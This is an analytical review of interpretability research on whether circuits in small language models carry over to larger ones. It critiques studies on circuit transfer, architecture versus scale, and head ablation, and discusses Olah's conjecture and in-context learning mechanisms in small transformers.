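Curt Tigges and colleagues (2024) compared whole circuits across Pythia models of different sizes and at different stages of training. They found that similar algorithms recur, although the heads that carry them out vary. The similarity is encouraging for anyone who studies small models, but because the heads vary, a list of heads from one model is of little direct use in another.

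Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to translate such lists. They gave each attention head and feed-forward layer in a small model a score for its importance to a task. A matrix W then converts the list of scores s into scores for the parts of a larger model:

predicted scores = s · W

To train W, they turned the predicted scores into a soft mask. A part with a high score keeps its normal activity, while a part with a low score mostly gets its activity from an altered prompt. Training adjusts W so that the masked model's predictions stay close to the full model's, with a penalty for keeping many parts. In the most demanding test, they trained W on five tasks and used it to predict the circuit for a sixth.

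The six tasks were identifying indirect objects, addition, subtraction, a multiple-choice task, and two sets of science questions. To evaluate a circuit, Shao and colleagues kept different fractions of the highest-scoring parts, measured faithfulness for each fraction, and took the area under the resulting curve. An untrained, random matrix scored about 0.25.

When circuits for a held-out task were predicted from the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 to the 3-billion one, they averaged 0.44, compared with 0.38 for a direct search in the larger model. The direct search was a weak comparison, because it hardly beat the random matrix on indirect objects (0.28), addition (0.26) and subtraction (0.25). The predicted circuits still contained some information, since they scored 0.51 on addition and 0.49 on subtraction.

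The small model's scores contributed to these results. When Shao and colleagues shuffled the scores before applying W, the result for subtraction fell from 0.49 to 0.25, and for the multiple-choice task from 0.48 to 0.27. On the easier science questions, it fell only from 0.47 to 0.40, probably because W had learned which parts of the larger model are useful for almost any task.

Transfer was much weaker for other pairs of models. For the multiple-choice task, Shao and colleagues report the best predicted score as a percentage of the score from a direct search. That makes weak results look stronger, since even a random matrix gets 0.25. The last column subtracts the random score first:

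| Models (billions of parameters) | Predicted | Direct search | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 to 3 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1 to 8 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3 to 8 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 to 3 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 to 3 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

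The test set for this task had only 50 questions, so small differences between the rows mean little. But in the Qwen family, the small model's circuit was clearly almost useless for predicting the larger model's.

Shao and colleagues suggest that predicted circuits sometimes beat the direct search because searches give cleaner results in small models. Their numbers don't fit this explanation well, since the direct search averaged 0.31 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.38 in the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.73 in the largest. The good result in the first row is more likely due to the direct search doing badly in the 3-billion-parameter model.

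They also tried the opposite direction, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to the smaller one, and describe it as often easier. It was easier when they trained and tested W on the same task, averaging 0.46 compared with 0.38. On held-out tasks, both directions averaged 0.44.

The results for the GPT-2 family are the most surprising. For indirect objects, a direct search scored 1.42 in GPT-2 medium and 1.30 in GPT-2 large, while the circuits predicted from GPT-2 small scored between 0.22 and 0.30. Yet Merullo and colleagues had found by hand that GPT-2 medium does this task with a circuit similar to GPT-2 small's. So this method can fail even when two models work similarly. The similarity here is in what the heads do, which a single score per head doesn't measure.

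### Does architecture matter more than size?

The difference between Llama and Qwen suggests that size may not be the main obstacle. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, makes this argument from three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models. The experiment removed attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage to a task:

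| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated random tokens | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The smallest Pythia model couldn't continue the random tokens, so its entry for that task doesn't describe a working circuit.)

Pythia and Qwen2.5 models differ more between the two families than between sizes within each family. Venkatesh attributes this to the design of the attention layers. In Pythia, each head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. Damage to the shared values therefore affects all heads in the group.

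However, this also makes the counts hard to compare. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, six heads share each set of values. If each removal in that model disables a whole group, as Venkatesh's explanation implies, the six removals in the second row affect up to 36 heads, more than the 22 in the Pythia model of similar size.

Another problem is that, in the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both indirect objects and facts is in the first layer. Early heads often process the input in ways that every later computation needs, so removing one can ruin two unrelated tasks even if the head isn't part of a specific circuit for either. Venkatesh's controls removed heads from other layers, so they don't rule out this explanation.

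The families also differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The paper reports a sudden change between the two smaller Qwen models, but its figures are inconsistent. The number of removals needed for factual recall in the smallest model is eight in the text but one in the results table. The evidence supports the claim that the model family matters, but does not yet show that grouped query attention is the reason.

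### Three models with about a billion parameters

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE to see how much models differ when size is not a factor. OLMoE has seven billion parameters but uses only about one billion of them for each token.

Xu grouped heads by what they attend to, for example the previous token or the name that should come next, and mean-ablated each group. As a control, Xu did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table shows the group whose removal lowered accuracy most, with the change in percentage points:

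| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Previous-token heads (−82) | S-inhibition heads (−32) | Name movers (−18) |
| Naming a year after a given year | Heads that attend to the given year (−69) | No group had much effect | Previous-token heads (−6) |
| Next item in a series | Heads selected for attending to the latest item (−38) | Heads selected for attending to the latest item (−81) | Previous-token heads (−58) |
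| Recalling who lives in which city | A mixed group with three induction heads (−16) | Previous-token heads (−32) | Previous-token heads (−38) |

Previous-token heads are the main cause in five of these 12 cases, and on the last task they have similar effects in two models, so Xu's conclusion that no two cases have the same main cause with a comparable effect is too strong. The large drop for OLMo on the third task is also weak evidence about that group of heads, because removing random heads from the same layer caused an average drop of 58 points.

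The first row is more informative because GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects is well known. Pythia 1B also has heads that attend to the right name, but removing the top five raised its accuracy by 7 points. Someone who searched Pythia 1B for the name movers described in GPT-2 small would find heads with the right attention pattern and draw the wrong conclusion about what they do.

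In OLMoE, how much the S-inhibition heads matter depends on the measure. Removing them left accuracy unchanged but reduced the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names from 3.95 to 0.95.

These numbers warrant caution because Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. The wording or tokenization of the prompts probably explains the gap and may have affected the other models too.

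Xu also had only one training run of each model. He and colleagues had already found that different training runs of the same model can rely on different numbers of heads. The differences between Xu's three models could therefore be partly due to chance variation between runs, and the same might be true of differences between larger and smaller models. Separating the effect of size from chance would require several runs at each size, which none of these studies had.

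These studies also cover a narrow range of models. Shao and colleagues used nine models, Venkatesh six and Xu three, and the largest has eight billion parameters. Shao and colleagues note that most work on circuits stops at about this size. One exception is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. According to Venkatesh, the standard techniques worked on Chinchilla, but the researchers only partly understood what the parts they found represent.

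### Olah's conjecture about confused concepts

In 2019 the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, suggested that larger models may be easier to understand than smaller ones over a wide range of sizes. Evan Hubinger described Olah's views in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), and Olah called the description "pretty accurate".

According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, the simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat more powerful models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer. For example, the image classifier InceptionV1 is more powerful than AlexNet and easier to interpret. Olah expected this trend to continue until about human-level performance, after which the concepts would still be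 clear but increasingly alien to people.

If Olah is right, the kind of small network one studies matters a great deal. A five-unit network for modular addition has all the capacity its task requires, so it belongs with linear regression at the easy end. A language model that can only just identify an indirect object has to handle all kinds of text with too little capacity, which would put it in the confused middle. Olah had some experience with small networks, and in a comment on the post listed visualizing really small ones among several early approaches that turned out to be dead ends.

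Some results from other networks fit the conjecture. Networks for modular addition became easier to describe as they got wider, and the wider weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues had smaller circuits. When Frankle and Bau pruned an image classifier too far, it lost its detectors for objects and scenes sooner than its detectors for simpler concepts. For language models, the best support may be Yin and Steinhardt's finding that larger models rely more on heads that represent a task such as "make it plural". Such a head arguably has a clearer concept than one that copies whatever followed the current token last time.

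But none of the comparisons between language models measured how clear a concept is. Venkatesh counted heads, but a concept could be clear or confused whether the model uses 28 heads for it or one. The scores that Shao and colleagues used measure how well a set of parts reproduces the model's behaviour, whether or not anyone can say what the parts represent.

Daniel Filan made a related objection in a review of Hubinger's post. Better image classifiers appear to have concepts close to human ones, but one can't reason about these concepts with much confidence without knowing how the network constructs them. Filan added that a system can be hard to read even if its concepts are easy to understand. Humans easily understand human concepts, but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring.

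In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked whether turning a toy network of about 100 neurons into readable code would be a good test. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah, replied that they were already attempting this with a fairly sophisticated vision model. That choice was reasonable if Olah's conjecture is right, because the larger model might be easier to convert.

### Tracing first and shrinking afterwards

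In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) reversed the usual order by first finding the mechanism in a full network and then building the smallest network that contains it. The full network was a two-layer transformer of width 64, with attention and a feed-forward part in each layer.

The network was trained on sequences from K Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between a fixed number of states, here ten, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each sequence came from a single chain, and the network had to predict the next state without a label identifying that chain.

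Suppose there are two chains with the states 0 and 1. Chain A usually switches to the other state, and chain B usually stays where it is. After the sequence 0 1 0 1 0, the network can predict the next state in two ways:

- It can look at what followed 0 earlier in the sequence. Both times it was 1, so it predicts 1. This is a version of the induction head that averages over all earlier matches.
- It can look at the pairs 01, 10, 01, 10, recognise chain A, and use what it has memorised about chain A to predict 1.

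Both methods give the same answers here, but only the first works for a chain that was not in the training data. The second needs fewer observations when the chain was in the training data.

To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues mean-ablated one connection at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. They found both methods. For the second, which they call a task recognition head, the first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors, and the last feed-forward layer ψ combines the average φ with the current state:

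φ = average of λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) over the sequence

prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

When they replaced φ with the average from another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to that other chain.

The network's method depended on the number of chains. It memorised the chains if there were fewer than about 94, and otherwise first developed an induction head. If there were more than that but no more than an estimated 7,000, it would eventually switch to memorising. Close to 94, networks that differed only in their random seed used different methods.

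Gibson and colleagues built minimal networks only after that, one for each mechanism. The one for the induction head has eight adjustable numbers, not counting its preferences for certain positions, and two of them largely determine its behavior. δ controls how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and β controls how strongly the second layer attends to places where the copied previous state matches the current one. If both are very large, the network is a perfect induction head.

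With so few numbers, the researchers could calculate how training changes each one. In the full transformer, the induction head appears suddenly after a long period of little progress. The calculation showed that small statistical regularities in the sequences slowly push both numbers up from zero, until the softmax makes their effect grow very quickly. It also predicted that the wait would grow in proportion to N/log N, where N is the sequence length, so going from 128 states to 1,024 should make it about 5.6 times as long. Experiments confirmed this in the minimal network and in a transformer without its first feed-forward layer, although the theory doesn't cover more sophisticated training methods.

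The minimal network for task recognition has no attention. It receives the pairs directly and averages their vectors. The maximum number of chains it could usefully memorise grew roughly exponentially with the length of φ, and removing one hidden layer from ψ reduced that number about tenfold. Unexpectedly, with enough chains and a φ of about 100 numbers, one for each possible pair of states, the network also predicted new chains well without an induction head. Gibson and colleagues then forced the transformer's second attention layer to attend equally to everything, and found that the transformer could do this too.

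This order avoids the main weakness of shrinking first, because the researchers already know that the mechanism occurs in the larger network. The minimal version is still a simplification, since it leaves out the first feed-forward layer, which the induction head in the traced network mostly works through. The "full" transformer is also tiny by the standards of language models. Nobody has yet traced a complete task recognition circuit in a large language model, although the heads that produce function vectors could be part of one.

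Shrinking the network first could easily have hidden the second mechanism. Elhage and colleagues left out the feed-forward layers to make their transformers easier to read, but a task recognition head needs them. In the example, both chains spend half their time in each state, so the network has to represent pairs of states to tell the chains apart. Averaging any linear representation of the pairs only recovers how often each state occurs, so the network also needs a nonlinear step, which the first feed-forward layer supplies. A researcher who had removed that layer for simplicity would have found only the induction head.
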